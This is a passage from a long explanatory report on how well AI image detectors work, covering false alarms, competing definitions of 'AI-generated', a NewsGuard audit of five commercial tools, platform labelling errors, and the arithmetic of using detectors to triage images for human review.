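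Developers can't collect misleading edits as easily, because a small change may go unnoticed until somebody finds the original, days after the image has spread. Developers can make their own edits for training, as B-Free's did, but B-Free still missed most of the AI images in WildAIGC-Bench. Training on social media images isn't enough either. PE-518 was trained partly on WildRF's training images and scored 99.4% on WildRF's test images, but it detected fewer than a quarter of the AI images in WildAIGC-Bench.

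Nobody has yet tested PE-SMP on WildAIGC-Bench, so the closest available comparison is PE-518. Both detectors use versions of Perception Encoder and score above 90% on Chameleon and WildRF. PE-518's results show that such scores do not guarantee good performance on the images in fact-checks. But PE-SMP might lose less accuracy on those images, because it uses a larger version of the encoder and leaves it frozen. Yu and colleagues retrained PE-518's encoder, which may have made that detector depend too much on its training images.

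PE-SMP may also do worse on new fakes than on Chameleon and CommunityAI, because Perception Encoder, the model Guo and colleagues built it from, may have seen similar pictures, or even some of the same ones, in training. The AI images in both datasets come partly from Civitai and Liblib, two AI-art sites. Zhou and colleagues found that pages from these sites became much more common from 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and developers train many vision models on images from the web. Zhou and colleagues' analyses support this kind of explanation for modern vision models in general, but did not include a controlled training experiment.

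PE-SMP's main weakness is probably small edits. It averages its features over the whole picture, so a change in one corner may hardly affect the score. Guo and colleagues also tested a version of it on images that software had restored from real pictures, where only fine details differed. It was 79% accurate on brightened low-light photographs and 67% accurate on enlarged low-resolution images.

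## False alarms and the unsettled meaning of "AI-generated"

A detector's error rate depends partly on what counts as AI-generated. Suppose someone uses AI to blur the background of a photograph, and a detector flags the result. The flag is correct if the label covers every use of AI, but it is a false alarm if the label covers only invented scenes. Users usually see a single score and no explanation of which definition applies.

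### What the label could cover

"AI-generated" has at least four reasonable definitions. The narrowest covers only synthetic images, where AI generated the whole scene. A wider one covers any picture in which AI changed the apparent facts, for example by adding a missile. A third covers every picture containing pixels from a generative model, however trivial the change. The broadest also covers photographs that AI processed without inventing anything, for example with the sharpening software on many phones.

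| Case | Whole scene generated | Facts changed by AI | Any generated pixels | Any AI processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene generated from a written description | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile added with AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile added with ordinary editing software | No | No | No | No |
| Speck of dust removed with a generative tool | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background blurred with AI | No | Usually not | Depends on the tool | Yes |
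| AI sharpening on a phone | No | Usually not | Depends on the phone | Yes |

The narrowest definition suits decisions about whether a person or thing exists, such as a dating site's check on a profile picture, but it works poorly for news. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes real photographs posted by another Reform MP, Lee Anderson, in which somebody had changed the ethnicity of supporters and rewritten a sign to insult them. Under this definition, those pictures would pass as genuine because a camera recorded the original scene.

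Newsrooms, insurers and courts mostly want to know whether somebody changed the facts a picture shows. That depends on what the picture is supposed to prove, so software can't settle it from the picture alone. Blurring the background is harmless in a portrait, but in a war photograph it may remove the landmarks a checker needs to find the location.

Knowing why someone edited an image doesn't settle whether it is AI-generated either. John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), shared a photo of a press event with garbled writing on the signs. Other photos of the event showed clear writing and a darker billboard. The party said it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real", according to Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online*. It did not say whether it had used AI. The picture was still good evidence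 of who attended, but not of what the signs said.

A rule against any generated pixels suits photo competitions that ban generative tools and researchers who want to keep AI output out of a training set. Software can also test for this more directly, because a watermark or provenance record may show that someone used a generative tool. But the rule treats using AI to remove a speck of dust the same as using it to add an explosion that never happened. Many image generators also redraw the whole picture when a user asks for a small change, so a photograph that looks almost untouched may consist entirely of generated pixels.

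The broadest definition would cover a large share of ordinary phone photos, so it is nearly useless as a public label. The definition still matters to someone who needs to measure or read a detail, such as the edge of a skin lesion or a digit on a distant number plate, because sharpening can distort that detail.

### NewsGuard's test of five tools

In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how commercial detectors handle edited photographs. The test, described in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), started with 15 genuine images related to the war between the United States and Iran from Reuters, the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Google Earth.

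They then used AI to make two edited versions of each image, with ChatGPT editing five images, Gemini five and Grok five. For the light edit, they asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edits changed the image's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship, putting smoke over a nuclear facility or swapping flags. They submitted all 45 images to each of the five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

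| Tool | Unedited images flagged, of 15 | Lightly edited, of 15 | Heavily edited, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 (7%) | 13 (87%) | 15 (100%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) | 14 (93%) |
| ScamAI | 6 (40%) | 14 (93%) | 12 (80%) |
| Hive | 0 | 4 (27%) | 11 (73%) |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 (27%) | 5 (33%) |

Hive's result for heavy edits is uncertain because the article gives it as both nine images and 73.33%, which would be 11 images. The table uses the percentage.

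Across all five tools, 10 of the 75 verdicts on unedited images (13.33%) were false alarms, six of them from ScamAI. Hive and Sightengine had no false alarms but were the weakest on heavy edits, although Hive may have been only one image behind ScamAI. Part of the reason is probably that they flag images less readily. AI or Not had only one false alarm and missed no heavy edits, but it flagged nearly all harmless and misleading edits, so it could not separate the two.

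The definition of "AI-generated" changes these results a lot. The next table scores the same verdicts under two definitions. The middle columns count both light and heavy edits as AI images, while the last two count lightly edited photographs as genuine.

| Tool | False positive rate, any AI edit | Balanced accuracy, any AI edit | False positive rate, heavy edits only | Balanced accuracy, heavy edits only |
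|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 7% | 93% | 47% | 77% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 83% | 50% | 72% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 73% | 67% | 57% |
| Hive | 0% | 75% | 13% | 80% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 65% | 13% | 60% |

AI or Not's false positive rate rises from 7% to 47% when the definition of "AI-generated" narrows, although its answers stay the same. It is the best tool if any AI edit counts, and Hive is the best if only misleading edits count. (If Hive caught nine heavy edits, its score falls from 80% to 73% and AI or Not is best under both definitions.) Under the narrowest definition, which counts only wholly synthetic images, every flag in the audit is a false alarm because all 45 images started as real ones. The audit therefore does not measure how many wholly synthetic images the tools would catch.

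All five tools agreed on only 10 of the 45 images, and most of the disagreements were about edited images. Hive and Sightengine accepted every unedited image, so the tools disagreed on an unedited image whenever another tool flagged it. The counts in the first table imply that this happened for 6 to 10 unedited images, which leaves 25 to 29 disagreements among the 30 edited ones.

Differing definitions explain some of those disagreements, but others were clear misses. In one case, the researchers had AI write "No Kings", a slogan from protests against President Trump, on a photograph of an Iranian missile. Three tools flagged the result, but two classified it as real, which would be correct only under the narrowest definition of "AI-generated".

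The sample is too small to rank the tools with confidence. A detector that wrongly flagged 18% of such images would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right, so Hive and Sightengine may well produce false alarms on other photographs. ScamAI's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each tool, so the audit is a better guide to what the public would see than to what a paying company could buy. The instruction for light edits also let the AI decide which parts of a war photograph were "unnecessary", so some edits may have removed something important.

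### The makers' explanations

Two of the companies gave NewsGuard different accounts of what their models are meant to flag. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said that its model classifies a real photograph with an AI filter as manipulated, because even minor enhancements leave traces. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model is for fully generated or heavily edited images, and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. ScamAI flagged 14 of the light edits and Sightengine flagged four, which fits these descriptions. But ScamAI also flagged six unedited images, which are false alarms under any definition, and Sightengine missed ten of the heavy edits that its base model is supposed to catch.

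The detectors' makers mostly blamed false alarms on image quality. Ng said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, also mentioned low quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, listed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said news images from conflict zones often have several of these.

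Baroud's explanation is plausible, and it would fit B-Free's many false alarms on reposted photographs from X. But two other tools accepted all 15 images as real, so false alarms were avoidable despite the images' quality. If he is right, ZeroGPT is also less reliable on war photographs, where a wrong answer can do a lot of harm. He advised journalists to combine detectors with source checks, reverse image search and metadata.

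Users get little warning of this from the companies' advertised figures. ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy on its website and notes that this varies by type of media and attack. AI or Not advertises 98.9%, from its own evaluation on a public academic dataset. Neither figure is much use for judging an edited photograph unless the user knows how the company classified such photographs in its test. Hive did not reply to NewsGuard.

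### How false alarms help people deny real events

In March 2026, false claims circulated that an Iranian missile strike had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself at a café to show that he was alive. Users on X then shared the clip with a result from Hive's detector, which put the probability of AI generation at 96.9%, and anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts said this proved he was dead. Comparisons with other pictures and videos of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues think that a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background, and that this caused the high score.

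If so, the tool may have detected a real trace of editing, and the mistake lay in what people concluded from it. A video with a blurred background can still show a real man. The accounts inferred from a high score that AI had generated the whole video, and from that, that the man had died. Hive's wording made the first inference easy, because it described the video as likely to be AI-generated rather than possibly edited.

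People who want to dismiss a real picture can also try several detectors and post a screenshot of only the result that suits them. Few readers would repeat the test. In NewsGuard's audit of five tools, between 6 and 10 of the 15 unedited images (40% to 67%) were flagged as AI-generated by at least one tool.

This adds to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. When a detector wrongly flags a real picture, people who want to deny it can cite a numerical score from an apparently neutral source. It is unclear how many people change their minds as a result. Many of the accounts that shared the Hive result were already hostile to Netanyahu, and people can deny a picture without any technical evidence, so they would still have a motive to do so even if better detectors took away this argument.

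### Mistaken watermark results

A positive watermark check is normally stronger evidence than a detector's score, so people are more likely to believe it when it is wrong. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's SynthID check had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

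The posters' denials are not conclusive, because an assistant may have used an AI feature in a photo app without mentioning it or without thinking of it as AI. Google's decision to change the tool suggests the company saw a problem with at least some results or with how the tool presented them.

Even a correct result doesn't settle what counts as "AI-generated". Google told Full Fact that a watermark cannot show whether AI generated a whole image or only modified an existing one. The phrase "made or edited" reflects this limit. But *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (GadgetBond, 2026) includes a picture of the SynthID website with a different verdict, "This media was made with Google AI". A politician who used a Google tool to brighten a photograph could reasonably object to that wording.

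People who ask a chatbot instead may get a guess. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Gemini to generate a picture of the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Donald Trump and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's subsequent answer was that Grimace had been added to a real photo of the two men. The answer was right that AI was involved but wrong that the synthetic image was an edited photograph, and anyone who trusted it would have believed in a meeting that never took place.

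Gemini has also given conflicting answers about the same file. When The Intercept (2026) asked it about the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, in the first test it reported signs of manipulation with Google's AI, but in the third it said that Google's AI had not made the image. Lead Stories had a similar problem with a video. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reports that Gemini contradicted its earlier watermark result, apparently because it mixed up results within a chat. Under certain conditions, this consistently produced both false positives and false negatives. Starting a new chat for each file might avoid this fault.

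### Platform labels on ordinary edits

Meta began adding AI labels to a wider range of posts in May 2024. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, it applied the labels when it detected standard AI indicators in an image or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI. Photographers soon complained. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) reports that one of them, Peter Yan, asked the head of Instagram why his picture of Mount Fuji was tagged "Made with AI".

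PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) then tested what triggered the label. The writer used Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop, to remove a speck from the sky in a beach photograph, and Instagram labelled the uploaded result. Two older Photoshop tools, the Spot Healing Brush and Content-Aware Fill, could have removed the speck just as well without triggering the label. The label therefore depended on the choice of tool, which a viewer would probably not guess from the words "Made with AI".

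PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) makes the same complaint about a photographer who removes a trash can from a scene. The argument is right that the tool should not matter to someone who wants to know what was there. But by the same reasoning, if the missing trash can matters, a picture edited with the older tool also needs a label.

Meta has since renamed the label to "AI info" and moved it for edited pictures. According to its help page, when signals indicate that AI only modified a post, the label does not appear on the post itself, and users can find the details in the options menu. Meta applies a different standard to adverts, where significant AI edits can include generating a new background.

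Mistakes continued after these changes. In September 2026, users reported an "AI Content" label on photos edited with the background remover in Canva, a design program, while AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, calls background removal a non-generative technique. The software selects pixels to delete but need not create any, so only the broadest definition of "AI-generated" would cover photos edited this way.

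People whose images are mistakenly flagged on Instagram can now lose part of their audience. On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content. Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly post such content will no longer appear in recommendations to new accounts. Obviously unreal pictures and minimally edited ones need no label. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) lists cropping and brightness changes among the exempt edits.

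The exemptions bring the rule closer to a test of whether a picture could mislead someone, which is more useful to viewers. Enforcing it is harder, because an AI indicator in a file may show only that somebody used a generative tool, not whether they removed a speck of dust or added a missile. Instagram said that its systems "may not always get this right" and that creators can request a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). A review may help a photographer whose pictures sell for years, but it helps much less with a news photograph, which may lose most of its potential audience in the first day.

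## Using detectors to choose which images people check

The strongest case for detectors is triage, in which software scores every image and people check the ones it selects, starting with the most urgent. The detector only has to be good enough to sort a queue. A wrong flag does much less harm when it only leads a person to examine the picture than when it automatically leads to a public label or a loss of audience. A tool that misses 40% of AI images can't show that a photograph is genuine, but it can still save reviewers a lot of time.

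### A million images

Suppose a service receives a million images, 1% of which are AI-generated. Its detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1.57%, the rates that Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini on images from fact-checks and news reports.

AI images flagged: 10,000 × 60% = 6,000

Photographs flagged: 990,000 × 1.57% = 15,543

The detector flags 21,543 images, about 28% of which are AI images, and misses 4,000 AI images. At ten minutes an image, checking every image would take about 166,700 hours, while checking only the flagged ones would take about 3,600. If reviewers checked the same number of images chosen at random, they would find only about 215 AI images.

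The same steps give precision for any detector and any queue. Recall times prevalence is the share of all images that are AI images and flagged. The false positive rate times the share of photographs is the share that are photographs and flagged. So:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

In the example this is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.015543), or about 0.28.

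Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the check × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The odds before the check are 1 to 99. The ratio of recall to false positive rate is about 38, so the odds after a flag are 38 to 99, which is again a probability of about 28%. Odds are useful here because they separate the effect of the detector, which sets the ratio, from that of the queue, which sets the starting odds. For an image that the detector does not flag, the ratio is (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false positive rate), or about 0.41, so the chance that the image is AI-generated falls from 1% to 0.41%, or one in 245.

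The table compares the example with a queue in which 10% of images are AI images, and with a weaker detector that has 55% recall and a 15.06% false positive rate. The weaker detector's balanced accuracy is 70%, about the same as the best system achieved on the Community Notes images.

| | 1% AI images | 10% AI images | 1% AI images, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images flagged | 6,000 | 60,000 | 5,500 |
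| Photographs flagged | 15,543 | 14,130 | 149,094 |
| Precision | 28% | 81% | 3.6% |
| AI images missed | 4,000 | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Hours of review | 3,600 | 12,400 | 25,800 |

The weaker detector finds nearly as many AI images but gives people seven times as much checking work. When AI images are rare, the false positive rate therefore matters much more than a few points of recall. Even so, the 25,800 hours of checking that the weaker detector requires is less than a sixth of the time needed to check every image.

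These precision figures are uncertain. Gemini's 1.57% false alarm rate comes from 10 false alarms among 638 photographs, so its true rate on similar photographs could plausibly be from 0.85% to 2.9%. That alone would put precision in the example between about 17% and 42%. The rate may also be very different on other kinds of photograph. B-Free, for example, made far more false alarms on reposted pictures from X than on news galleries. An organisation deciding how many reviewers to hire should measure the rate on its own images.

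It can also raise precision without changing the detector, by running it on a queue where AI images are more common. About 16% of the noted images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X were AI-generated. If Gemini's error rates held there, then in every 1,000 images it would flag 98 of the 163 AI images and 13 of the others, a precision of 88%. But it would leave about 590 miscaptioned photographs unflagged, all from posts that a volunteer had called misleading. A high score is therefore a good reason to check an image in such a queue sooner, but skipping images with low scores would miss these photographs.

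### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a miss, a review and a false alarm cost. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $3.33. Assuming that the check gives the right answer, it is worth doing when:

chance that the image is AI × cost of a miss > cost of a review

An insurer or an online shop can estimate which photographs are worth checking, because missing a fake costs roughly what it pays out on the false claim. With the error rates and 1% prevalence above, a flagged photograph is worth checking if the claim is for more than about $12, and an unflagged one if it is for more than about $815. So a shop refunding $30 mugs would check only the flagged photographs, while an insurer covering $5,000 car repairs would want to check all of them and use the detector's scores only to decide the order.

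Those amounts assume that every AI image in a claim is fraudulent. Some customers will have used AI only to brighten a dark photograph. If half of the AI images were harmless edits like this, both amounts would double.

False alarms can also cost more than the reviewer's time, since an honest customer has to wait and may be asked for more evidence. Adding that cost gives:

chance of AI × cost of a miss > cost of a review + (1 − chance of AI) × cost of delaying a genuine claim

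If a delay costs the shop $20 in lost goodwill, it is worth holding a flagged claim only if the claim is for more than about $64. For the mug, it would be cheaper to pay the refund and accept some fraud.

To choose between two thresholds, an organisation should look at the extra images that the lower one would flag. Suppose lowering the threshold raises recall from 60% to 70% and the false positive rate from 1.57% to 5%. In the million-image example, reviewers would check about 35,000 more pictures and find another 1,000 AI images, so each extra find would take 35 checks and cost about $117. The overall average of eight checks per AI image found would understate this cost. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if missing an AI image costs more than about $117.

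All of this requires a detector that gives a score. Gemini returned only "real" or "fake" in the test, so there was no threshold to adjust. The team also has to convert scores into probabilities, and the simplest way is to look back at images it has already checked. If 30 of the last 100 images that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 turned out to be AI-generated, the next image in that range has about a 30% chance of being AI-generated too. A team with a fixed number of hours doesn't need a threshold. It can check images from the highest score down until time runs out.

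### Review, label or remove

An organisation can send the images a detector flags to a reviewer, or it can label or remove them automatically. The detector makes the same errors in each case, but their consequences differ.

| Policy | Hours of review | The 15,543 wrongly flagged photographs | The 4,000 missed AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for review | 3,600 | Wait until a person clears them | Pass unchecked |
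| Label automatically | None, apart from complaints | Carry a false public label | Appear without a label |
| Remove automatically | None, apart from appeals | Disappear unless the owner appeals | Stay up |

Automatic labels take little effort, and labelling an image wrongly does less damage than removing it. Since June 1, 2026, Meta's systems have scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labelled those with AI-generated images or video, and advertisers cannot opt out, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. But viewers who get used to the labels may assume that an unlabelled image is genuine, which makes the 4,000 misses more harmful than they would be without any labelling.

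Removal requires much higher precision. Acting automatically makes sense only when the chance that an image is AI exceeds:

harm of acting on a genuine photograph ÷ (harm of acting on a genuine photograph + harm of a miss)

If wrongly removing a photograph is as bad as leaving up a fake, removing flagged images does less harm than leaving them up only when more than 50% of them are fake. If wrongly removing a photograph is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. In the example, 28% of the images the detector flags are fake. To reach 90% with the same recall and prevalence, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.067%, less than a twentieth of the 1.57% measured. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, an organisation would have to test about 4,500 photographs without a false alarm. The test that produced the 1.57% figure contained only 638.

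A platform can combine several policies. It could label an image automatically when it finds a watermark or provenance record, which is stronger evidence than a detector's score, and send images that have only a high score to a reviewer. It could limit removal to copies of images that a person has already checked.

### Ranking by reach and harm

Sorting by score alone puts an obviously synthetic cat above a doubtful picture of a collapsed bridge. A better ranking also takes account of how many people will see an image and what could happen if they believe it:

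priority = chance that the image is misleading × expected further views × harm per view

At equal harm per view, an image with a 90% chance of being misleading and 200 further views has a priority of 180. One with a 5% chance and 100,000 further views has a priority of 5,000, although no sensible threshold would flag it. Harm per view is a matter of judgement, so a few broad levels are probably better than precise values. For example, a false evacuation order might get ten times the weight of a celebrity picture.

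The formula uses future views because a check cannot undo past ones, and a fast-spreading post may reach most of its audience within hours. Ranking images by reposts alone would tend to place AI images too low, since on X they drew few reposts relative to likes.

Checking the account is sometimes better than checking the image. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, found that accounts specialising in automated AI content produced more than 80% of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results. One decision about such an account can cover hundreds of posts. ChannelX (2026) reported in July that TikTok planned to test better detection of accounts that post AI spam about politics, financial advice or medicine. This would prioritise accounts by potential harm as well as reach, since false pictures on these topics could do real damage.

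### Checking what the detector missed

Reviewers who see only flagged images never learn what the detector misses. If recall falls because a new generator has come out, they will find fewer AI images, which they could mistake for a real decline. Somebody has to check a random sample of the unflagged images to notice the problem.

Estimating recall precisely requires people to check a large random sample of the unflagged images. In the example, 978,457 images are unflagged and 4,000 of them are AI images, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four. Finding four is consistent with about 1,100 to 10,000 misses in total, or a recall of 37% to 85%. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the recall range to 52% to 68%, but checking it would take almost half as long as checking all the flagged images.

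Reviewers' own mistakes can also outnumber the real finds. If they wrongly judged 1% of genuine photographs to be AI, a sample of 1,000 would produce about ten false finds along with the four real ones. Reviewers therefore need to check sampled images more carefully than usual, at least when they think the detector missed something. The count also leaves out any AI image that fools both the detector and the reviewer.

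Testers can also estimate recall without having people verify images, by adding known AI images to the queue and counting how many the detector flags. With 400 of these images, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. But this method covers only the generators and edits that the tester thought to include, so random checks are still needed.

### Combining detectors

Adding a second detector and flagging any image that either one flags will catch more AI images, but it will also add false alarms. When AI images are rare, the false alarms quickly outnumber the AI images caught. In the test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini and B-Free had better balanced accuracy together than either had alone. In the million-image example, however, combining them could cut precision from 28% to about 14%. Reviewers would find about 1,300 more AI images, but they would have to check up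 to 25 more images for each one. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if half the queue were AI images.

That was an unusually good pair. Across all 80 pairs of a visual detector and a general multimodal model, the median gain in recall was 9.4 points and the median rise in the false positive rate was 9.0. In the example, those medians would mean about 96 extra checks for each additional AI image found.

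The opposite rule, flagging an image only when both systems flag it, reduces false alarms but misses more AI images. Applied to Gemini and B-Free, it caught only 139 of the test's 600 AI images (23%). The rule might suit automatic labeling, where false alarms are harmful, but not a search for as many fakes as possible.

The ratios of several detectors can be multiplied in the odds form of Bayes' rule only if the detectors' errors are independent, and often they are not. Multiplying them anyway can turn a few moderate results into unjustified near certainty. If the ten visual detectors in the test had missed images independently, all ten would have missed the same image about 23 times, but this happened 94 times. All eight general multimodal models missed 89 of the same images, where independence would predict one or two. Some images are hard for every system of a given type, so adding a fifth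 similar detector helps little. Adding a different type helps more. For example, Gemini caught 45 of the 94 images that every visual detector missed.

### Labelling on large platforms

TikTok requires people to label realistic AI content, and adds its own labels using detection models and provenance records. TikTok (2025) reported a total of over 1.3 billion labelled videos in November 2025. ChannelX reported over 3 billion by July 2026, an average of roughly 7 million new labels a day between the two dates. These totals cover videos rather than images, and they don't measure how well the system works. Measuring that would also require knowing how many AI videos went unlabelled and how many labels were wrong.

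In an independent audit in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share of images, at 55%.

In a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
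|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with analysing pixels. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI pictures that Instagram recognised, although Meta marks them with a standard metadata field. Reading that field would be much easier than improving a detector, but it would not help with images from people who strip the metadata or choose a tool that adds none. Recall on deliberate fakes is therefore probably lower than these figures.

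AI Forensics looked at posts that appeared in search results instead of making its own. About half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts. Neither organisation's figures show how often platforms label genuine photographs as AI, which is also needed to calculate precision.

### Child protection

Investigators of child sexual abuse have used triage for much longer. In the United States, technology companies report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million files from companies. Analysts label files by content and by the apparent age of the children. Software then computes a hash, a short code that identifies a file, to recognise the same picture when it arrives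 again. Only 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images were unique, so matching spares staff from viewing many pictures twice. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400.

Matching cannot find new images, so companies also use classifiers that estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Google's Content Safety API, for example, gives each file a priority for human review, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. OpenAI announced its own classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on November 16, 2026. After a test on user-uploaded pictures, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). These figures imply that precision is about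 1.9 times as high, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that organisations can use the classifier only if they have a way to review and report flagged images. OpenAI also published details of its evaluation, which is rare in this field. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers, and that the published results let platforms use a child safety system as effectively as possible.

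Those figures measure how well the classifier finds abuse. The classifier also gives a separate signal for whether AI may have made the image. Fortune (2026) reports that when a new image arrives, investigators have to work out whether it shows a child who is in danger now. A California prosecutor quoted in ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* said in 2024 that investigators were spending hours on that question alone.

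In child abuse investigations, a false alarm is the dangerous error. CameraForensics' *AI image detection for investigators* (2026), from a company that sells forensic software, warns that a tool may classify a camera image as AI-generated and lead investigators to overlook a real child. This would probably happen often. NCMEC has classed 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would be less than 1% of that year's 21.2 million unique images and videos. At a prevalence of 1%, 72% of the flags in the million-image example are wrong. If investigators put flagged images at the back of the queue, most of them would be real.

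The true prevalence may be higher, because people do not recognise every AI image, and it is probably rising. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Error rates on this material may also differ from those on news pictures. Even so, a detector's precision would have to be extremely high to justify setting aside the images it flags.

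Even a correctly flagged image can involve a real victim, because offenders also use AI to alter existing abuse images of real children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material. A detector can reasonably move an image up the queue when it looks like a new photograph, but a high AI score is not a reason to stop looking for the child.

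## What people and detectors achieve together

The triage calculations assumed that a reviewer who checks a flagged image gets the right answer. That is reasonable if the reviewer can find an earlier copy or call the photographer. But reviewers sometimes have only the picture and the detector's score, and then adding a person may not improve on the detector alone. The person helps only if they make different mistakes from the detector and can tell when it is wrong.

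### When a second judgement helps

Suppose a person and a detector each judge the same 100 images. The person gets 70 right and the detector 80. When they agree, the answer stands. When they disagree, the person sees the detector's verdict and decides whether to switch. The number of correct final answers is then:

both right + (only detector right × share of correct advice followed) + (only person right × share of wrong advice rejected)

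The table compares a case in which their errors are unrelated with one in which they tend to fail on the same images.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 66 |
| Only the detector right | 24 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 16 |
| **Correct final answers if the person:** | | |
| always knows whom to believe | 94 | 84 |
| follows 80% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice | 86 | 80 |
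| follows 90% of all advice, right or wrong | 79 | 79 |
| follows 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice | 75 | 74 |

The detector alone gets 80 answers right. A person who judges well when to trust its advice adds six correct answers if their errors are unrelated to the detector's, but almost none if the errors overlap. Someone who nearly always defers to the detector just reproduces its results.

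The rates in the last row come from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, judging headlines and spotting deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. In the example, someone who switched at these rates would do better than a person working alone but worse than the detector.

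### People and models on photographs used as evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how far people's errors differ from those of AI models on the kind of photographs submitted in small legal disputes. They collected 200 genuine pictures in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, faulty clothes and receipts, and left out anything that looked professionally staged. GPT-4o described each photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. Six image generators then each made one picture from every prompt, giving 1,200 synthetic counterparts, with no selection for the most convincing ones.

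The researchers recruited 136 people without forensic training. Each person judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images, with "unsure" as an allowed answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Four multimodal models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, judged all 1,400 images with the same response options. The percentages below exclude "unsure" answers.

| | People | Average of four models | Gemini 3 Flash |
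|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs accepted | 64.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Fakes caught, by generator: | | | |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 28.0% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 35.0% |
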